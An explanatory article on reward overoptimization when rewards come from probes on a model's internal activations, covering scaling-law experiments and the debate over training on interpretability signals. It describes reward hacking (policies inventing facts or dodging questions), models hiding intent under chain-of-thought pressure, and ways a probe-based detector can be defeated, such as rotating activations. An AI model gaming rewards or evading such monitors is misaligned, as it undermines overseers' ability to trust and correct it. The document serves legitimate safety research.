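# Measuring reward overoptimization when the reward is read from a model's internal concepts

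## Readouts of a model's concepts and their use as a reward

Reward overoptimization occurs when training keeps raising a score while the quality that the score stands for gets worse. To study it, researchers optimize a language model against an imperfect score, the proxy, and grade the results with a more trustworthy score, the gold, which they don't use in training. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises but the gold falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. Their proxy was a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. More recent experiments take the proxy from the numbers that the language model itself computes while producing its answer.

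### Activations, probes and features

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Multiplying these probabilities token by token gives the probability of a whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, "policy" means this distribution, and also the model being trained or sampled from. The model computes its probabilities by passing each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, typically of thousands of numbers, and these vectors are called activations.

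A readout is any function that turns activations into a score for a concept, such as honesty or correctness. The plainest kind is the linear probe. To build one for honesty, a researcher collects texts with the labels "honest" and "dishonest", runs the model over them, and records the activation *h* at some chosen layer. She then fits a vector of weights *w* and an offset *b* so that the score

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*

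comes out high on the honest texts and low on the others. (The product *w*·*h* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results.) The language model's own weights stay as they were.

For example, a probe with *w* = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and *b* = −0.5 might read an activation of only three numbers, *h* = (2, −1, 0.5). The products of their entries are 1.6, −0.3 and −0.2, which sum to 1.1, and adding *b* gives a score *s* of 0.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), converts this score into a probability of about 0.65 that the text is honest. If the first entry of *h* falls from 2 to 1, the score drops to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the probe now classifies the text as not honest, even though the text itself may be no less honest than before.

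A sparse autoencoder produces readouts without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and its strength on a given token serves as a score. Someone still has to work out what the feature stands for, usually by reading the passages where it is strongest. Wiblin, who interviewed the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda in 2025, says that sparse autoencoders were the field's biggest bet and fell short of early expectations, while simple probes turned out surprisingly effective.

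### Why anyone would reward a readout

Most rewards in current training are based on the model's output. For example, a test suite runs the model's code, or a person or another model reads its essay. This works well when the output can be checked exactly. Otherwise, the model is rewarded for whatever looks right to the judge, and a persuasive falsehood gets as much reward as the truth. Some things developers care about also never show in the output. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives two examples in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026): whether a model did something for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it could tell that it was in training or being observed.

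A readout-derived reward is a training or selection signal computed from a readout. If the model already has a concept of honesty somewhere in its activations, perhaps training can target that concept instead of its outward signs.

The idea predates the experiments. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the AI's internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as the user's intention, then finding the internal process it uses to search for plans and rewiring that process to aim at the concept. This method edits the network directly and uses no reward. It assumes that the concept exists inside the network in a form people can recognize and that there is a search process to redirect. Commenters on the post disputed the second assumption at length.

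Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, came closer to using a concept as a reward. He imagined a future system that learns by reinforcement roughly as he thinks the brain does. It would learn the concept "human flourishing" from human language, and its designers could then attach a very high value to the activations associated with that concept. Byrnes noted that if the designers find those activations by recording which neurons fire when somebody in a video says "human flourishing", they may have found the concept of "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'" instead. He proposed checking when the neurons are active and what they connect to. He did not choose "I am being helpful" as the target because its labels would have to come from cases of sincere helpfulness, which look the same from outside as helpfulness with an ulterior motive. Both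 problems also apply to fitting a probe for honesty today.

A more ordinary motive is cost. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train a model to produce fewer hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Checking such statements takes an expert, or a large model with web search, and neither is fast or cheap enough to grade every answer in a training run. Goodfire paid for the checking once, to label the data used to fit the probes, and then graded answers with the probes. Some 360 training steps cost about $2,500. The company estimates that the same money would have covered three to five steps with the large model as judge.

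Goodfire offers guesses about why a model's activations carry information about truth that its answers fail to use. One is that models also write fiction, so invention is sometimes the task. Another is that earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident errors because fact-checking was too slow to include. Or the network may check a fact in one place and generate the claim in another, with a poor connection between the two.

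A reward model with a linear final layer is basically a probe on its own last activations, as a comment under Nanda's post points out. One difference is that reward models are trained on preferences between answers, while probes are trained on labels for whether a concept is present. The more important difference is which model's activations produce the score. A reward model is normally a separate network that stays fixed while the policy trains. A probe can be applied to the activations of the policy being trained (a live reader) or to those of an unchanged copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text (a frozen reader). Goodfire used a frozen reader.

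### Goodhart's law and the dispute over training on internals

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A probe's accuracy is measured on texts and activations from before training. Using the probe as a reward then changes what it reads, and the policy may drift toward answers that score well without having the property. With a live reader, the way the network encodes the concept can also change during training (representation drift), so that the old *w* no longer represents what it did. Researchers can check for this by fitting a new probe on the current policy's activations. If the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the network still encodes the concept, but in a different way.

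Work on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, gives some precedent. OpenAI found that penalizing "bad thoughts" in that text left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the model hide its intent. It recommends against putting strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. Whether activations behave the same way has to be tested separately.

Many people concerned with AI safety already oppose using interpretability techniques to train a model. Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), collects the standard statements of this view. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In March 2025 Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the practice a name that stuck: "The Most Forbidden Technique is training an AI using interpretability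 techniques." Byrnes agrees that the practice deserves its bad reputation, but he defends some versions of it.

The usual argument for the prohibition is that interpretability should serve as a test set. Developers train on behaviour, then look inside the model to check whether the good behaviour is sincere. If they have already trained on what they see inside, a clean result could mean either that the model is honest or that the detector has stopped working. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* explains this failure as a form of natural selection. Training on a detector removes the bad behaviours it catches, but further training for capability creates new ones. Over many rounds of this, the bad behaviours that survive are those the detector misses. The post therefore recommends that evaluators test an older version of the model, from before any such training.

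Nanda accepts that this is the strongest concern. He argues that researchers should study what the technique does, not that developers of leading models should adopt it. In his view, all training optimizes some proxy for the desired behaviour, so it is odd to object to training on internals when nobody objects to training on outputs. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to be worth reserving as a test, since he knows of no lie detector that he would trust. "Using internals in training" covers several practices, and their risks differ greatly. A developer can add the probe's score to the loss and differentiate through it, which gives training precise information on how to defeat the probe. She can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, with no gradient passing through the probe, or alter the activations directly. Nanda worries more about any of these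 if she keeps refitting the probe during training, for instance every hundred steps, because training then pushes the model towards being unreadable by any probe. He thinks that after training against a single fixed probe, one could probably fit another that works.

A commenter on the post replied that the charge of inconsistency misses the point, which is to keep some detector out of training. The commenter argued that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals, but those who train on the internals have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected companies to treat any useful method as harmless until somebody proves otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A reply argued that the internals can provide more than one detector, since a non-linear probe may still work when a linear one fails, and a probe for one concept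 may still work when a probe for another fails.

In much of this debate the two sides are addressing different questions, because one is mostly defending research and the other is mostly objecting to deployment. Where they address the same question, they disagree about empirical matters that argument can't settle. Nanda says he doesn't know, for example, how much harder a probe is to break when gradients don't pass through it, or whether a new probe would still work on the trained model. An experiment with a proxy reward and a gold reward can address such questions if it also measures how good the probe was at the start and how strongly training optimized against it.

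### Measuring the readout and the pressure on it

Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Best-of-*n* is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy. The experimenter samples *n* answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. Even this can lead to mostly dishonest answers being selected when the proxy is a probe with an excellent AUROC. In an invented example, half of a model's answers are honest, 2% of the dishonest ones score above every honest answer, and the other 98% score below every honest answer. The probe's AUROC is then 0.98. A single random answer is honest half the time, and the best of six is honest about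 93% of the time. But a hundred samples have a 63% chance of including at least one of the high-scoring dishonest answers, which would then be selected. The best of a hundred is therefore honest only 37% of the time, which is worse than picking an answer at random, even though its proxy score is higher on average. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it averages over all pairs of honest and dishonest answers, while selection from many samples depends on the few answers with the highest scores.

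Policy-gradient reinforcement learning does change the weights. The policy samples answers, the proxy scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. In its basic form the update follows the average of

(*r*(*y*) − *r̄*) ∇ ln π(*y*),

where *y* is an answer, π(*y*) its probability under the policy, *r*(*y*) its reward and *r̄* the average reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that raises ln π(*y*) fastest. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies this direction, which is why no gradient passes through the probe.

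To compare runs, experimenters need a common scale for how far optimization has taken the policy from where it began. The usual choice is KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, normally the model before training, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

with the sum running over all possible outputs. Suppose that a model can answer only "yes" or "no". The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training "yes" has 0.9 and "no" has 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which makes about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two policies in this example gives 0.51, so the order matters, and KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

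Plotting proxy and gold scores against KL divergence is straightforward when the proxy is a reward model that scores text and people's preferences define the target. With a readout, both the gold score and the KL axis need to be reconsidered. A test suite can serve as gold for working code, but it is unclear what could serve as gold for honesty, since the probe's own labels may be in doubt. It is also unclear how to interpret the curves, because KL divergence measures only changes in the output, while the score from a probe reading the model being trained can also change with the model's activations.

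## The reward-model experiment and its results

Measuring a small decline in quality requires many human judgments at many points in a training run, and these are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They used these scores to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimized a language model against the smaller models and graded the results with the large one. Because the large model could grade any answer at little expense, they could track the gold score throughout optimization.

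### The design

The policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. The policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The team trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict these labels, using 90,000 of the pairs for training and the other 10,000 for testing. The team then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-*n* or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how far the policy moves at each update.

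The gold reward model is deliberately larger than every proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and that a proxy smaller than its gold model is similarly limited in how well it can capture the gold model's scores.

Raw scores from different reward models don't share a scale. A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

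The proxies' scores also had to be rescaled because their training labels were too certain. A reward model converts a difference in scores into a probability with the logistic function. If the gold model scores two answers at 1.0 and 0.8, the implied probability that the first is better is 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55, but the label records only that the first one won. A proxy trained on many such labels will exaggerate differences. After the experiments, the team multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that best matched the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs. Otherwise, part of the gap between a proxy curve and a gold curve could be a difference in scale.

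The paper illustrates best-of-*n* with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy of 12 million parameters. The answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of a hundred was a muddled answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold score varies this erratically on any single question, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

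### Two formulas for the gold curve

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence from the initial policy follows from *n* alone:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To see why, rank all the answers the policy might give by proxy score, and let *u* be an answer's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of *n* samples has probability density *n u*^(*n*−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(*n u*^(*n*−1)) under that density, which integrates to the expression above. The divergence is therefore the same however good or bad the proxy is. The expression can overstate the divergence when several answers tie or repeat, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats it only as an upper bound.

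Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of *d* = √KL. They tried various formulas for the average gold score *R* and settled on one for each method:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α controls the initial rise and β the eventual fall. Both are fitted separately for each method and proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. The team tried versions without this defect, but one extrapolated worse and another needed an extra coefficient.

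Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d*\* = α/2β, with a height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of *d* at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln *d* − β, so the peak is at *d*\* = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β*d*\*.

For best-of-*n* with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. It already reaches 0.99 at 16 samples, so an experimenter who stopped at a few hundred would see no fall. At 60,000 samples the score has dropped only to 1.16, and it returns to zero at about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 at about 20 nats and returns to zero near 148 nats.

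The best evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is that it predicted later data. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then sampled up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the new gold scores fell close to the extrapolated curve. They also extrapolated the formula for reinforcement learning from low to high divergence, but they had not chosen that formula before seeing the later data. The proxy scores were harder to model. They rise roughly in proportion to *d*, but a straight line fits them poorly.

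In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that under best-of-*n* the average gold reward either moves in one direction as *n* grows or reverses exactly once. They state it for any bounded gold reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy's ranking, 1 again between the 99.9th and 99.95th, and zero everywhere else. Its average is then 0.11 at *n* = 2, 0.01 at *n* = 10 and 0.25 at about *n* = 1,400, after which it falls again. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the gold reward changes direction at most once from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. That assumption seems reasonable for averages over many prompts, and a researcher who stops sampling at the first dip is relying on it.

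### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-*n*, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all sizes, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Because these changes are smooth, an experimenter can predict the peak for a proxy she hasn't trained yet.

More training data for the proxy also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. A proxy that guesses has a loss (average prediction error) of ln 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons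 reduced it to 0.655.

The team compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than expected. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. With only two sizes tested, these results may not generalize.

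Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Best-of-*n* searches close to the original policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence measures optimization well within one method but poorly between methods. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without changing either score. KL divergence has further problems as a measure when the reward is a readout.

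Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold score. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training sooner would have. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other runs.

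Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a KL penalty throughout, and their gold scores rose and then levelled off. They attribute the plateau to the penalty. In an exploratory run with a weaker one, the gold fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger ones. This fits the comparison with early stopping. But a plateau can conceal a good deal of wasted optimization. To measure it, they compute

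1 − (gain in gold)/(gain in proxy),

which is 0 when the gold keeps pace and 1 when none of the proxy's gain is real. At the end of training it averaged between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy.

The policies learned different habits from the two proxies, even though both proxies had learned from the same comparisons and were about equally accurate. A proxy's accuracy on held-out pairs therefore does not predict which habit policies will learn from it. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before this training. Policies trained against the Llama proxy invented far less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

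### Goodhart's law in the coefficients

Gao and colleagues interpret α and β with the help of a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant, who divided Goodhart's law into four kinds. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. Suppose that the proxy score equals the gold score *X* plus independent noise *Z*. Selecting high proxy scores then also selects lucky noise. If *X* and *Z* are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score *x* is

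*x* · Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

The fraction is the covariance of *X* with the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of *X* from the proxy. Independent noise adds to the variance but not to the covariance, so with a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer that scores 2 on the proxy then has an expected gold score of 1.6. Noise with a variance of 1 would lower that to 1.0. Noise of this kind makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it can't make the gold score fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues see the slower rise in the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve.

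They attribute the fall, and therefore most of β, to extremal Goodhart. As optimization continues, the policy's answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and would keep doing so long after extra length stopped helping. On this interpretation, large proxies have a smaller β because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

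The remaining two kinds matter less for the curves. Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy rewards something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and Gao and colleagues expected it to look like noise. Adversarial Goodhart arises when the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the formulas may fail for models that can.

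The experiment did not test whether the coefficients play these separate roles. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) supports the view that independent noise can't fully explain the fall in true quality. It proves that overoptimization won't occur if the proxy's error is independent of true quality and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are very rare. The reward models it examined did have light-tailed scores, so it attributes the fall to dependence between error and quality.

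This can happen even when answers stay within the training range. In one of the paper's examples, true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the mean receive a normally distributed error with a variance of 4, and all others receive no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but true quality averages 0.74 among answers with a proxy score above 1 and only 0.34 among those above 3, because nearly all of the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. A proxy that is noisier for some answers than for others can therefore produce the fall that Gao and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar answers, and β alone can't distinguish the two causes.

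### Fresh labels in several rounds

One remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's current answers, train a new proxy on them, and continue. The formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (*d*/*k*)(α − β ln(*d*/*k*)), and *k* of them make

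*d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*).

Using *k* rounds instead of one over the same distance *d* adds β*d* ln *k*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round to the peak at *d* = 4.48 reaches 1.79, while four rounds over the same distance would reach 4.28. Going from one round to two adds 1.24, and going from three to four adds 0.52. Gao and colleagues point out that *k* can't grow forever, since the formula must fail for very short rounds. Fresh labels also don't fix whatever α captures, such as noise.

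Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on a reward model of human preferences.) They used a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round, but for most variants the improvement tailed off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Training each new proxy on all the labels so far worked best. The gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed positive in the later rounds.

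This broadly agrees with the formula, but the most robust variant violates one of its assumptions. It reset the policy to its starting point at the beginning of each round, so the distances did not accumulate. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what Gao and colleagues had in mind, but it performed worst. That policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from better proxies, and little came from moving the policy further in short stages.

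### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train directly on preferences. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, compared with a reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. The experiments used policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far the policy could move from the reference policy. Without a reward model, there was no proxy score to plot. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

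Performance showed the same rise and fall under all three methods. Policies allowed to move further from the starting model often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest policy overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest did so much less. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, but in direct methods the policy also serves as the proxy reward model, since the change in an answer's log-probability is used as its reward. A larger policy therefore also means a larger reward model.

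The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in *d*, which is essentially the best-of-*n* formula, fitted them about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula did. The results confirm that √KL is a useful scale, but they can't show which of the two formulas is right.

There is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preferences leave most of the policy undetermined. For example, a question might have three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset might contain two conflicting judgments, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable. This is true of a policy that gives each of them 50%, but also of one that always gives C, which nobody has judged.

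### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a divergence budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain in gold grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*).

Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. More optimization is useless without more data, and the reverse.

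Their model treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The original policy chooses answers without regard to reward. The limit from divergence then takes only a few lines to prove. Let *Q* be the distribution of outcomes under the original policy and *P* the distribution under the optimized one. For any quantity *f*,

E_P[*f*] ≤ KL(*P*‖*Q*) + ln E_Q[e^*f*].

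This holds because the right side minus the left is itself a KL divergence, from *P* to a version of *Q* with its probabilities reweighted by e^*f*, and KL divergences are never negative. Now let *f* = *t*(*R* − μ), where *R* is the gold reward of the chosen answer and *t* is any positive number. Under *Q* the reward is an ordinary normal variable, for which the last term equals *t*²σ²/2. Writing Δ for the average gain under *P* and dividing by *t*,

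Δ ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2.

The right side is smallest at *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*). When *K* is 2 nats, no optimization method can raise the average gold by more than 2 standard deviations, and at 8 nats the limit is 4. The proof doesn't use the proxy, so the bound holds even if the proxy is perfect.

The amount of data limits how much the policy can gain, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers and contain no information about any others. If a fraction *p* of all answers suits a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the highest of about 2*pM* normally distributed values, which on average exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)). Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow in step with log(*pM*), so that each doubling of the data raises the budget by about 0.7 nats. The possible gain grows so slowly that, with *p* = 1, doubling what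 a thousand comparisons allow would take about a trillion comparisons.

They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on *M* comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The √log *M* curve also fit well when they drew the labels at random from the gold model's probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

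The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is good, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve in plain log *M* explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √log *M* with noisy labels. Only the larger proxies favoured the square root by a statistically significant margin. The team also never trained a policy. They used only best-of-*n* and a reweighting of sampled answers to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

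The theory also cannot predict a falling gold score, because it assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data. Gains on such a proxy are real on average, and unused budget does no harm. Actual proxies differ from this ideal, and the difference causes overoptimization. The law therefore gives an upper limit for the gold curve, and researchers still need an experiment to find where the curve for a particular proxy starts to fall below that limit.

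### Errors in the gold

In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the gold reward model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, a sponge, 0.48, so the experiment counts selecting the wrong answer as progress. The main limitation of the design is that the gold model both supplied the proxies' labels and scored the results, so the curves show only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. If the gold model overrates confident nonsense, the proxies learn to do the same, and a policy that exploits this error shows rising scores on both curves.

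Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the labels and what people want is a second source of overoptimization, which they did not measure. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Judges that had no part in the labelling provide a partial check. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models built on different base models and compared the result with judges from a third developer's family of models. The two gold models agreed on 91% of a sample of answer pairs, and the judges agreed with the combined gold model on 85% to 86%. Where two of these disagree, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell from the agreement rates which one, or how many errors they all share.

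## Why a readout can change without the output changing

A reward model's score is a function *r*(*x*, *y*) of a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, so the same text gets the same score at any point in a training run. A probe on the policy's own activations gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*; θ) that also depends on the policy's weights θ. Training changes θ, which can change both the answers the policy writes and the score the probe gives to a fixed answer. For example, the same answer may score 0.4 at step 100 and 0.9 at step 1,000.

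### Rotating the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, in which each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers. Each layer multiplies this vector by weight matrices, computes an output from the results, and adds that output back to the vector. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into scores for the possible next tokens. Probes usually read the residual stream too, so their *h* is this vector at a chosen layer.

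Let *Q* be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose *Q*ᵀ undoes the turn. Suppose that an engineer replaces every matrix *W* that writes to the stream with *QW*, including the table of token embeddings at the start. The stream then contains *Qh* wherever it used to contain *h*. She also replaces every matrix *W* that reads from the stream with *WQ*ᵀ. A reading matrix now computes

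*WQ*ᵀ*Qh* = *Wh*,

which is what it computed before. Every text therefore keeps its probability, and the KL divergence between the old and new networks is zero. But a fixed probe now computes *w*·*Qh* instead of *w*·*h*.

In two dimensions, an activation *h* = (3, 1) and a probe *w* = (1, 0) give a score of 3. A 90° anticlockwise rotation turns *h* into (−1, 3). The rotation loses no information, but the same probe now gives −1 because the value 3 has moved to the second coordinate and the probe still reads the first. A new probe fitted to the rotated activations is (0, 1), which gives a score of 3 again.

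Engineers apply such rotations to real models. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, states the invariance as a theorem and rotates the weights so that it can delete rows and columns from them. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same theorem to run models with four-bit numbers. In an unmodified network, however, the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share one rotation *Q*, because every layer adds to the same stream (*ARO*, 2026). SliceGPT gives each layer its own rotation, but this requires an extra matrix on the path between layers, and ordinary training can't create that matrix.

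### The condition that normalization imposes

Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, and the argument works only if this step is compatible with rotation. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

*N*(*h*) = *h* / √(‖*h*‖²/*d* + ε),

where *d* is the number of entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rotation doesn't change the length ‖*h*‖, so *N*(*Qh*) = *QN*(*h*), and the rotation passes through intact.

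Most models then multiply each entry by a learned gain, and the result depends on whether the gains are applied before or after the rotation. For example, gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 1) into (6, 1), which a 90-degree rotation turns into (−1, 6). Rotating first gives (−1, 3), which the gains turn into (−2, 3). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) solves this by merging the gains into the next reading matrix before rotating, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

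LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries. Subtracting first turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which rotates to (1, 1), whereas rotating first and then subtracting gives (−2, 2). LayerNorm is compatible only with rotations that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) in place or reverse it. SliceGPT avoids this restriction by moving the subtraction into the writing matrices, which converts the model to RMSNorm. Even without the conversion, the restriction leaves most of the freedom to rotate. A rotation of a 4,096-entry stream has 8,386,560 independent angles, and one that leaves (1, 1, …, 1) in place still has 8,382,465.

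Normalization also permits a simpler change. If the engineer doubles the embeddings and everything else that writes to the stream, the stream contains 2*h*, and normalization removes almost all of the doubling (ε keeps it from being exact). The outputs barely change, but the probe's score of 3 becomes 6. Its AUROC stays the same because doubling every activation preserves the ranking of answers. A researcher can avoid this problem by fitting the probe to normalized activations, but that doesn't solve the problem of rotation.

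### Two terms in the gradient

These examples prove only that such changes are possible. Whether training makes them depends on how it uses the score. The expected reward is the sum of π(*y*) *r*(*y*; θ) over all answers, and both factors depend on the weights. By the product rule, its gradient is the sum of *r*∇π plus the sum of π∇*r*. Since ∇π = π∇ln π, this gives

∇E[*r*] = E[*r* ∇ln π] + E[∇*r*].

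*Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011) gives the same formula for any reward that depends on the parameters. The policy term, E[*r* ∇ln π], changes which answers the model gives, and the readout term, E[∇*r*], changes how a given answer scores. A reward model doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so the readout term is zero when the reward comes from one.

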